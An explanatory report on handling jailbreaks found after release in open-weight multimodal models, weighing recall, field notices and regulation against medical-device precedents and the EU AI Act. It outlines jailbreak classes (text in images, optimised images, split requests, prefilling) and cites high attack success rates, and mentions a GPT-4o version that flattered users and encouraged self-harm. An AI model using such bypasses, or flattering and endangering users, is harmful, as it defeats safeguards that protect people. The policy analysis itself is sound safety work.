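# Managing safety vulnerabilities found after release in open-weight multimodal models

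## Open weights, multimodal models and jailbreak classes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish weights, as does OpenAI for a few of its models. A closed-weight model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers can use the model only through a website or programming interface.

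Most developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training was meant to prevent. Researchers and hobbyists keep finding jailbreaks long after a model is released, and a developer who has published the weights cannot change the copies other people have downloaded. Multimodal models, which take or produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video, are harder to protect because each added kind of input gives people another way to attempt a jailbreak.

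There are five competing views on what can still be done about a vulnerability found after release. Three are based on practices in medicine: the recall of defective devices, the field safety notice (a manufacturer's message telling users of a device about a hazard and what to do), and pharmacovigilance (the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines already on sale). The fourth view is that efforts should focus entirely on the decision to release, because little works afterwards. The fifth is that the weights should stay open and regulation should apply to what people do with them.

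The stakes depend on what the models can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this gap for cyberattack capabilities. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. The two performed about equally on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. AISI adds that once such a model is released, "its safeguards can be removed and it cannot be recalled".

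### What a release consists of

To release an open-weight model, the developer uploads its weights to a model hub, a site that hosts and distributes models, such as Hugging Face. The upload also includes a file describing the model's architecture and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short units, called tokens, that a language model processes. These files usually come with a licence, which sets out what a holder may do with the weights, and a model card, which describes the model's purpose, test results and known limits. Neither document affects how the model runs. A developer who learns of a flaw can rewrite the card on the hub the same day, but copies already downloaded will still have the old card or none.

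People download the files from the hub to their own machines, companies run them for customers, and other users upload them again elsewhere. Many also alter the model by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning), merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit cheaper hardware. Each altered version is a derivative, and it can inherit the flaws of the model it came from. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain with many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, in which it is hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. It is also hard to establish who has the model, because a hub's download count may include many downloads by the same company and miss copies made after the download.

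Casper and colleagues compare a hosted model with an open-weight one, both from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model. Outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face at the time of writing. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but each holder would have had to hear about it, download it and replace the old one. OpenAI could also have withdrawn the model from Hugging Face, but this would have stopped only new downloads from there, leaving existing copies in use. Casper and colleagues grant that withdrawal can make a model much less accessible, but they see no reliable way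 to stop people using and sharing the copies that exist.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up the power to replace the model, see the requests coming in, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break its rules. A company that runs its own model can do all of this, and can also use guard models, separate classifiers that screen the inputs or outputs. A developer can publish a guard model with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable, but anyone who runs the model can switch the guard off. Their paper lists sixteen open technical problems, from filtering training data to methods for tracing where a model came from. It leaves out incident reporting and the pulling and replacing of hazardous models because these are either not specific to open weights or not technical. The comparisons with medicine are about those institutional measures.

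### How a vision-language model reads an image

The most common multimodal design is the vision-language model, which takes images and text together as input and produces text. It is built around an ordinary language model, which converts each text token into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. The language model processes the sequence of vectors to estimate which token should come next, adds one token to its answer, and repeats the process on the longer sequence until the answer is complete.

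A picture has no tokens, so the designers add a vision encoder, a second neural network that converts an image into vectors. A typical encoder divides the image into small square patches and produces a vector for each. Another component, often a single projection layer, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives one sequence in which some positions come from the picture and others from the typed text. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaVA, which feeds the output of an image encoder called CLIP through a projection layer into a language model called Vicuna. Another of its examples, Qwen2.5-VL, handles video by sampling frames. Models that accept audio use the same design, with an audio encoder in place of the vision encoder.

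This design has no separate channels for instructions and for material to be looked at. Words printed in a photograph reach the language model as vectors, as typed words do, and can steer the answer in much the same way. This makes the model useful for most purposes, since a person can, for example, photograph a form and have the model follow the directions on it.

Safety training fits this arrangement less well. Developers show a model harmful requests and train it until a refusal becomes the most probable way to begin the reply. This produces a statistical tendency to refuse, which is strongest for inputs that resemble the training examples. Developers commonly build a vision-language model by adding an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. If nearly all the harmful requests in the safety training were typed, the later training can teach the model to understand a request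 in an image without teaching it to refuse that request as reliably. This explanation is an inference from how the models are built, and the size of the gap must vary between models because some developers add images to their safety training.

Cui and colleagues point to another difference between text and images, which would remain even if the training data were balanced. Text is discrete, so an attacker altering a prompt has to swap one token for another from a fixed vocabulary, but can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount because pixel values are continuous. A small colour image, 336 pixels on each side, contains 338,688 values that an attacker can adjust. Safety training can cover only a very small fraction of the possible combinations.

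### The main classes of multimodal jailbreak

A jailbreak class is a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, so blocking one example leaves the others working. A developer may train a model to reject one image, then find that an image with the same words in a different typeface gets through. Developers therefore need to manage the whole class after release. Four such classes recur in multimodal models.

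The simplest class of jailbreak puts a harmful request in an image as written text, beside a harmless-looking typed message. The model would refuse the same request if it were typed. People make these attacks by hand and need no knowledge of the model's internals. Cui and colleagues note that because of this, hand-made attacks work on many different models, though each harmful request needs its own image.

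An attacker who has a model's weights can compute how a slight change in each pixel would alter the model's output, and can use a program to adjust an image until a harmful answer becomes likely. The resulting optimised image may mean nothing to a human viewer. Unlike a hand-made image, a single optimised image can work for many different requests, but older ones seldom worked on any model except the one they were made for. Cui and colleagues report strong transfer from an image optimised against a single model, in tests that included six open vision-language models and three proprietary ones. The same flaw may therefore affect several developers' products at once, including products whose weights are not public.

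In a split request, the image carries part of the meaning and the text carries the rest. Either part can look harmless alone, and the harmful request exists only once the language model combines them. A guard model that checks the text and the image separately can pass both.

All of these attacks have counterparts in audio and video. An instruction can be spoken, a sound can carry an optimised disturbance, and a video can hold the decisive material in a few frames out of thousands. Longer recordings offer more places to hide something and take more work to screen. However, the transfer result of Cui and colleagues concerns still images and does not establish whether audio and video attacks transfer as easily between models.

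### Measuring an attack

The usual measure of a jailbreak's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which a model gives real help under a given attack. The rate depends heavily on who judges what counts as help and on how many tries the attacker gets.

A large study of text models shows how much these choices matter. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to 50 open-weight models from six providers. Two guard models graded each answer for how much it would help an attacker, and an answer counted only if both put it at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had 23 attack strategies, each in five variants, and computed two rates. The any-attack rate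 counts a request as answered if at least one strategy worked on it:

ASR(any) = (requests on which at least one strategy succeeded) ÷ (all requests)

The best-attack rate is the success rate of the single most effective strategy. It can't exceed the any-attack rate and can be much lower. For GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests, whereas the any-attack rate approached 100% for nearly every recent model in the comparison. Even without an attack, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of questions when each was asked 115 times.

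An attack success rate also leaves out how much the attack cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute behind the prefill study, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. For two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

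### The test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and what an attacker must control

Kimi K3.1 Pro went from hosted access to open weights within weeks. When Moonshot announced the model in October 2026, it opened hosted access immediately and promised the full weights by 4 November. Until the weights were out, a repair on Moonshot's servers would have reached everyone who used the model there. FAR.AI published its test of the model on 9 November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers started the model's answer for it with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

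The attack uses text, and the published summary gives no results for images, so the 99.4% figure does not measure a multimodal jailbreak. It does show that a very low rate of compliance with direct requests is little evidence of how a model will behave when the user controls how it runs.

The technique is called prefilling, and it works because of the way a language model writes. At each step *t* the model draws the next token from a probability distribution that depends on the request *x* and on the tokens already in the answer:

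P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Normally the model generates all of those earlier tokens itself. In a prefill attack, the attacker sets the first *k* of them, and the model continues from token *k* + 1 as though it had generated them. Safety training makes the model likely to refuse at the very start of its answer to a harmful request. If the attacker's opening already complies, the model is unlikely to refuse afterward.

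Struppek and colleagues found the weakness in every model they tested, and larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. They found some progress against generic prefills, which succeeded on 75% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking, compared with nearly 100% for most other models. Generic prefills succeeded on only 25% of requests when applied to the reasoning stage of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models in the study, but prefills adapted to that model's format brought the rate back to 99% or more. The researchers acknowledge that the requests were mostly general questions requiring little reasoning, that automated graders did the scoring, and that nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were factually correct.

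Prefilling requires access that many attackers lack. FAR.AI's test of another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, shows this most clearly. The model blocked every direct request but failed under three attacks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) lists what the attacker had to control for each attack. One item is the system message, the standing instructions that whoever deploys a model places before the conversation.

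| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What the attacker must control | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already circulating on social media | The user's prompt | 100% | about 15 minutes |
| False claim of special authority | The prompt and the system message | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Prefilled response | The prompt, the system message and the start of the response | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

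The attacks have almost identical success rates, but they require different kinds of access. Anyone who can type into a chat window can use the prompt-only jailbreak, which was written for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged on the new one. To prefill a response, a person must either run the model or use a service that allows prefilling. DeepSeek's own service allowed it, and the testers ran all three attacks through that service. A company that offers prefilling can remove the option for all its customers, but it cannot remove it for people who hold the weights, because whoever runs the software decides how the response begins.

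Most of the multimodal classes work through a chat window. A picture with words in it, an optimised pattern, or a request split between image and text requires only the ability to submit an image. An attacker may need open weights to compute the pattern, but anyone can send the finished file. Prefilling should also work on a vision-language model, because such a model also generates its text answer token by token, but this vulnerability would not depend on the model's ability to process images.

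### Two kinds of holder

Which of these attacks matter depends on who holds the model. A good-faith deployer runs it for a legitimate purpose and wants its safeguards to work. For example, a clinic might use a vision-language model to summarise scanned letters, or a shop might let customers send photographs to an assistant. The hostile input comes from outside, in a letter or photograph, and the clinic or shop is among those harmed. Such a deployer controls the system message and the start of each response, and can stop anyone else from changing them. The 99.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor measure of the danger from a deployer's customers, and the deployer's real problem is a jailbreak that works through an uploaded image.

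A misuser runs a copy of a model to get help that its safeguards should refuse. A jailbreak is convenient for this person but often unnecessary, because anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards entirely. Someone who attacks a clinic's or shop's service may have the same aims, but doesn't have a copy of the model and remains subject to any controls the deployer puts in place.

The distinction between holders who misuse a model and those who don't changes how one should read the technical literature. Casper and colleagues set output filters aside as having no distinct bearing on open weights because a user can trivially disable them, but they have misusers in mind. A clinic running the model has no wish to disable its filter. A measure that does nothing to stop misusers can therefore still be quite useful to other holders, and claims about "open-weight safety" are hard to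 interpret without knowing which kind of holder they concern. The proportion of each kind is hard to establish because their use of the models is so scattered.

### Five conditions for a remedy

Systems for dealing with dangerous products after sale, whether the product is a heart valve or a painkiller, rely on a handful of conditions that are easily taken for granted. A mechanism borrowed for open-weight models has to meet the same ones:

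1. The product can be identified. Somebody must be able to tell which models have the flaw, including derivatives under other names.
2. Its holders can be reached. There must be some channel by which a warning or a new version gets to the people running the model.
3. They want the remedy. A good-faith deployer usually will, if it does not cost too much work or performance. A misuser will not.
4. A remedy exists. For a whole class of jailbreaks this means something that acts on the weakness itself, or at least screens for it, since blocking single examples leaves the rest of the class working.
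5. Someone can be compelled to act. The law must be able to place a duty on a person or company within its reach, be it the developer, the hub, a hosting company or the deployer.

The importance of each condition varies by case. Compulsion can make up for a lack of willingness, and it may hardly matter where everyone is willing. The lack of a remedy is harder to compensate for, because even if a warning reaches every holder, they must either run a model they know is flawed or switch it off. In the GPT-4o episode, the conditions were easily met. The faulty product was a single version on OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI was the only holder and wanted to remove it, and the remedy was to restore the previous version.

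## The case for recall, on the model of defective medical devices

A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault in a heart valve can stop selling it. This is called a withdrawal, and it doesn't help the hospitals and patients who already have the valve. In a recall, the manufacturer tries to get the units already supplied returned, taken out of service or disabled. Device law makes the manufacturer responsible for both, and the first of the five views would make developers responsible in the same way for weights they have published.

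The developer is in the best position to act. It chose to release the model, knows the most about its training, and gained users, reputation or investment from the release. A clinic that runs a vision-language model cannot find a class of jailbreaks by inspecting billions of parameters, and its staff may never read the research that describes one. If nobody has a duty to get the faulty version out of use, everyone with a copy has to discover the problem on their own.

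A recall duty would also change what developers do before release. A company that expects to pay for a recall has reason to test more thoroughly, number its versions and record who receives them. The objection that developers cannot recall weights because they do not know who has them seems weak, since they chose a method of distribution that keeps no such record. A pacemaker manufacturer that threw away its sales records could not use their loss as an excuse.

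A recall can also be worth doing without reaching every unit. If half the clinics running a vulnerable model replaced it, their patients would be safer whatever the other half did. This reasoning holds for good-faith deployers but not for misusers, who would ignore the recall and keep their copies. Even among willing deployers, the benefit depends heavily on what the recall requires, and medical device recalls often don't require returning the device.

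### How a device recall works in the United States

US law defines "recall" broadly. *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, classes both removals and corrections as recalls if the product breaks the law and FDA would otherwise take legal action over it. A removal takes the device from where people use it. A correction repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is, and may consist only of monitoring the patient.

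A manufacturer that learns one of its infusion pumps can deliver too much of a drug normally starts the recall itself. It must report to FDA within 10 working days of beginning any correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health. FDA asks how many pumps the company made, how many are still in distribution and how many customers bought them directly. The company also proposes a recall strategy, which covers whether the recall will extend to wholesalers, retailers or users, and whether the public needs a warning.

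The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes according to the hazard. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

| Class | Hazard from using the device | Recalls | Median working days until FDA closed the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 350 | 610 |
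| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 3,468 | 457 |
| III | Harm unlikely | 116 | 416 |

The medians understate how long recalls take because they cover only the 1,408 recalls that FDA had closed. Another 62% of the total were still under way.

Once the strategy is in place, the manufacturer writes to its direct customers. The letter identifies the lot or serial numbers, explains the hazard, tells customers what to do with the product and gives them an easy way to reply. Customers who have sold the product on must pass the message down the chain. The manufacturer then carries out effectiveness checks, contacting all or a sample of the recipients to verify that they received the letter and acted on it, though some recalls involve no such checks. FDA may do its own audit by phone, e-mail or visit. The agency closes the recall when it judges that the company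 has made all reasonable efforts, so a recall can end with units still missing.

If a company refuses to act and the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, FDA can order the company to stop distribution immediately and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using the device. After offering the company a hearing, FDA can extend the order to a full recall. Congress gave the agency this power in 1990. FDA has used it four times, most recently in 1992, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

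GAO found that manufacturers had identified the problem themselves in 96% of the recalls it examined. Only one recall in the five years followed a formal FDA request. The power to order recalls is still useful, since companies may well recall products voluntarily because they know an order could follow. But voluntary recalls leave much of the control with the manufacturer. FDA officials told GAO that they cannot require a manufacturer to change its strategy for a recall it started itself. In one case, FDA wanted a device removed, while the manufacturer wanted only to change the instructions. The company agreed to removal after a series of emails and teleconferences.

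Under the federal rule on compulsory recalls, as reproduced by LegalFix, FDA may extend a recall to wholesalers, retailers or users such as hospitals, but may not require the recall of a device from individuals. The company must notify individuals instead, so a person can keep a dangerous device at home even under the strongest order that US device law provides.

### EU device law and the tracing of individual devices

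The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses narrower terms. It defines a withdrawal as a measure to keep a device in the supply chain from reaching more customers, and a recall as a measure to get back a device that has already reached the end user. Repairs and software updates belong to a wider category of corrective action, which manufacturers announce in field safety notices. National authorities that find an unacceptable risk can require the manufacturer to restrict, withdraw or recall the device, and can impose measures themselves if the manufacturer does not act.

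Every device has a unique device identifier, a two-part code. The first part identifies the manufacturer and the type of device, and the second identifies the production unit by lot number, serial number or, for software, version. A change to a program's algorithms that affects its performance or safety requires a new first part, whereas a small bug fix changes only the second. Manufacturers, importers and distributors must also be able to tell the authorities whom they bought a device from and whom they supplied, for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants. Hospitals must store the codes of the highest-risk implants, so an investigator can follow one from the factory to the hospital that used it.

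Part of this process is possible for model weights. Anyone can compute a model file's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that in practice is unique to the file's exact contents. A clinic with an unaltered copy could compare its hash with a published list and know within minutes whether it has the recalled version. But fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the hash, so a derivative will not match the list even if it has the same flaw. Weights also have no equivalent to the chain of sales records.

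### How many devices a recall reaches

The obvious measure of a recall's success is the share of units that it deals with:

Reach = (units returned, destroyed or corrected) ÷ (units supplied)

24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, cites the Sedgwick recall index as counting 219 device recalls covering 146.63 million units in the first quarter of 2026. That total is the number of units subject to recall, and it does not show how many the manufacturers recovered or repaired.

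The most direct evidence on whether recalls reach the affected devices comes from GAO's *Medical Devices*, a 2011 audit that sampled 53 Class I recalls begun between 2005 and 2009. Companies had finished their work on 40 of these by the time of the review, but in 21 of the 40 they had not corrected or removed every device. GAO found that some companies could not locate their customers, and some customers could not locate the device. Shops had sold products such as glucose test strips to people who may never have heard of the recall. In a recall of 1,400 tracheal tubes, only 200 were returned, and the company thought customers had probably used the rest.

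One case in the audit resembles the problem that misusers pose for a model recall. A company had sold a magnetic device for treating back pain and arthritis without FDA's clearance or approval. Buyers refused to return it despite FDA's warnings, presumably because they were convinced that it helped them. Misusers have an even stronger reason to keep a recalled model.

Notification also failed among people who had good reason to cooperate. During a recall of an implantable drug pump, FDA investigators made 68 checks with physicians. In 14 of them, the physician had not received the notice or did not remember it, yet the investigators marked the recall as effective in six of those cases. They also found problems in 35 of 67 checks on a recalled defibrillator, generally that the user had not received the notice or had not followed it. FDA has since tightened its procedures and set thresholds,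 which vary by class of recall, for the proportion of devices it expects companies to correct or remove.

These results support the view that an incomplete recall can still be worthwhile, since FDA accepted that companies had done enough in all 40 finished cases. However, the comparison makes recalling open weights look more effective than it would be in one respect. Many of the missing devices were disposable, and a syringe can do no further harm once somebody has used it or thrown it away, whereas a copy of a model that a recall misses will work just as well ten years later.

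A more recent recall shows how much a company's reported success depends on what it counts. In June 2021 Philips recalled machines that help people breathe during sleep, along with some ventilators, because foam inside them could break down and users could inhale the particles. MedTech Dive puts the total at more than 15 million devices. By October 2026 Philips had dealt with all 2.685 million "actionable" US registrations for its sleep therapy devices by replacing the device, paying the owner or providing another remedy. A registration is actionable if it contains the information Philips needs, so the total leaves out owners who never registered. Philips finished the steps its US plan required for these devices in July 2026, five years after the recall began. It had also been slow to start the recall. According to ProPublica, journalists found that Philips had received thousands of complaints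 before then and had not notified FDA.

AI-enabled medical devices are a closer comparison, because many of their faults are in software. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices with FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 recalls and more than 935,000 units. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearing the device. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

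*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower count of 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. Pure software may fail less often, or its makers may repair it without calling the repair a recall. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that were not labelled as recalls, so their count could miss such repairs too. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) traced 42% of 162 recalls to software design.

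All three studies measure how often recalls happen, not how many units they reach. The long list of unresolved recalls is still informative, because device makers are regulated, know which hospitals bought their products, and can often fix the fault with an update. If their recalls stay open for years, a developer with anonymous users should expect to do worse.

### The Sprint Fidelis recall

Some recalled devices stay in patients because removing them would be dangerous. The best-known example is the Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire, or lead, that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Its manufacturer, Medtronic, stopped selling it in October 2007 because some leads were fracturing. A fractured lead could cause the defibrillator to give painful shocks for no reason or to fail when the patient needed one. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the leads worldwide, and Medtronic had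 identified five deaths to which a fracture might have contributed. The FDA classified the recall as Class I.

Hospitals could return the leads still on their shelves, but Medtronic and its medical advisers recommended against removing working leads from patients. Scar tissue grows around a lead and attaches it to the vein and the heart, so pulling it out can tear either. Medtronic's data at the time showed about 2.3% of the leads failing within 30 months, though the rate rose as the leads aged. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* reviews the results of extractions. In one series, doctors extracted 248 Fidelis leads, left 51 in place when simple traction failed and did not attempt extraction for another 169. Major complications occurred in 8.1% of patients, one of whom died. Another centre had one death in 308 extractions.

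Most of the leads therefore stayed in place, and the recall mostly meant looking after the people who had them. Doctors reprogrammed the defibrillators to watch for electrical signs of a fracture. In 2008 Medtronic added software that sounded an alarm when a lead seemed to be failing, and doctors could load it into defibrillators already implanted. This is ordinary practice for implants. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that companies often ask doctors to discuss with patients whether removing a device is riskier than leaving it in. Critics think the practice goes too far. KFF Health News' *Unpacking the FDA's Non-Recall Recalls* contrasts recalled chicken nuggets, which consumers must return or throw away, with heart implants that doctors may keep using even though the government considers them potentially deadly.

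The Fidelis case is a useful precedent for open weights because it shows that a recall can serve a purpose even when the product cannot be recovered. To the extent that the recall worked, it did so because each patient had a doctor who knew about the lead and could see the patient again, and because the defibrillator could accept new software. A developer of open-weight models has neither advantage. Removal, however, is much easier for a good-faith deployer that learns of the flaw than it was for a Fidelis patient. Taking out a lead could kill the patient, whereas a clinic can delete a model in seconds, with little trouble beyond finding a replacement. The developer's difficulty is reaching deployers, and anyone it fails to reach gets no follow-up at all.

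### The EU's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had an explicit recall power over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as a base for other products. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which gives the current text, allows the Commission to ask a model's provider, usually its developer, to comply with its obligations under the Act. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

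Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes this as the last of three escalating powers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally request measures under Article 93. It may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measure, and the Commission can make commitments offered in that dialogue legally binding. Although the measure is called a "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

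Because these steps take time, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. For open weights, this amounts to a withdrawal, since it stops further supply. The regulation does not limit interim measures to this example, but it does not specify any way to act on copies that people already have.

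An interim order also requires a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, and a class of jailbreaks is not necessarily a breach. The basic obligations for general-purpose models mostly concern documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce dangers of this kind. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission might therefore find a serious multimodal flaw in a smaller vision-language model and still lack grounds for an urgent order.

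The Act's definition of "recall" is also hard to apply to open-weight models. It defines the recall of an AI *system* as any measure aiming to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once it has been made available to deployers. It does not separately define the recall of a *model*, although Article 93 refers to recalling one. Under the system definition, a developer could do little directly about downloaded weights. Returning a file achieves nothing because the sender still has it, and only the holder can take a copy out of service or disable it.

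However, the definition covers measures "aiming to achieve" these results, as the EU's definition for medical devices does. A developer could plausibly satisfy a recall request by taking down its files, contacting the companies it knows to be running the model and telling everyone else to stop using it. The developer would then only have to try to achieve the results, and the Commission could judge its effort much as FDA judges whether a manufacturer has done everything reasonable. This reading is an inference, and neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled the point.

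The definition also has a gap that resembles the American rule on private owners. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using an AI system for personal, non-professional activity, so a recall in the Act's sense would not extend to a hobbyist's copy at home. For the same reason, it would not cover many people who misuse the model.

No request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model appears to have become public in the four months since the power took effect. The Commission had signalled that it would start gently. The AI Act Service Desk's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as a first tool of choice, with formal powers available if dialogue is not enough. A private agreement reached in such a dialogue might never look like a recall to outsiders. Christoph says that the unit supervising models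 with systemic risk is small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Providers of some important models also have more time to comply. If their models were placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, they generally have until August 2027, according to the law firm WSGR. DeepSeek-R1 was first released in January 2025, before the cutoff, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was released three days after it.

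Under the Act, the power applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity counts even if the model is free, so Moonshot and DeepSeek are covered when they offer weights for download in Europe. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, but the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about them. It can still impose a fine, but collecting it would be difficult if the company has no European office, customers or assets, and such a company has much less to lose than one that earns money in the EU.

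The power is even more limited for derivatives, because Article 93 applies only to providers. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission could therefore ask Moonshot to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro but could not use Article 93 against most people who publish altered versions of it.

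### What happened when developers withdrew models and data

Developers have occasionally taken down models and datasets without a regulator's order. On 15 April 2024 a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, a family of text models, on Hugging Face. It removed the weights within about a day, explaining that it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before release. Other people had already copied the files and soon reposted them on the same site, as the models' Apache 2.0 licence allowed. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, so the episode is weak evidence of how people with copies would react to a serious flaw, but it does show that a developer can lose control of a popular model within a day.

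Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, was trained on part of LAION-5B, a dataset of almost six billion links to captioned images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material, with more than a thousand confirmed images. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, immediately took it offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links. People who had the old dataset could use this version to clean their copies.

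Cleaning the list of links could not alter a model already trained on the images. Thiel had recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, which had published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, did not remove it until the end of August 2024, eight months later, and gave no detailed reason. Another account on the site soon offered the same weights, and many derivatives remained in circulation.

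Google reacted much faster in 2025, but withdrew much less. At the end of October, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, had generated a false accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models in a browser. It said that Gemma was meant for developers and that other people had been asking it factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and the downloaded weights were unaffected. The removal restricted one route to the model to keep it from the people most likely to misunderstand it, and may have been adequate for that purpose.

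In none of these cases did removing the files from the developer's page put an end to the model or dataset, and the reason is easy to state. After a device manufacturer stops selling a product, the number in use can only fall:

Devices in use = supplied − returned − discarded or used up

With open weights the holders can make more:

Copies in existence = downloaded − deleted + copied by holders

Withdrawing a model limits the first term on the right to its value on the day the page came down, but doesn't change the last term. People are most likely to copy the models they most want to keep, so withdrawal probably works best for models with few users.

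Deleting a model's page still has some effect on good-faith deployers. Many programs fetch a model automatically from its Hugging Face address. When Runway deleted its page, programs that relied on that address and had no stored copy stopped working until somebody changed the settings. The failure served as a crude, unexplained notice to people Runway could not have identified. A developer could give better notice by replacing the files with a message that describes the flaw and links to a corrected version.

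### Licence clauses on updates and restriction

Some developers have tried to reserve a recall power in the licence. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, let the licensor restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" if the user violated the licence. It also let the licensor update the model electronically and required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Google's original terms for Gemma, from February 2024, contained similar language about restriction and updates.

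A licence clause that lets the developer restrict a model remotely is of little use without a technical means of doing so, and neither Stable Diffusion 1.5 nor Gemma came with such a mechanism. The clause could matter on a service that the developer runs, or in court, but a court case requires the developer to know who is using the model. The clause also applies only to users who violate the licence, so it would not cover a clinic whose assistant is jailbroken by text hidden in a patient's letter.

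The duty to use the latest version fits that clinic better. A company's lawyers can read it, and a deployer that keeps a vulnerable version after hearing of a corrected one may find it harder to defend itself if someone is harmed. But "reasonable efforts" sets no deadline, and the newest version may be slower, larger or worse at the deployer's task. When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, newer models in the family had been available for well over a year, and many people had kept using the old one because they preferred it. The clause also treats a routine upgrade the same as a repair for a dangerous flaw.

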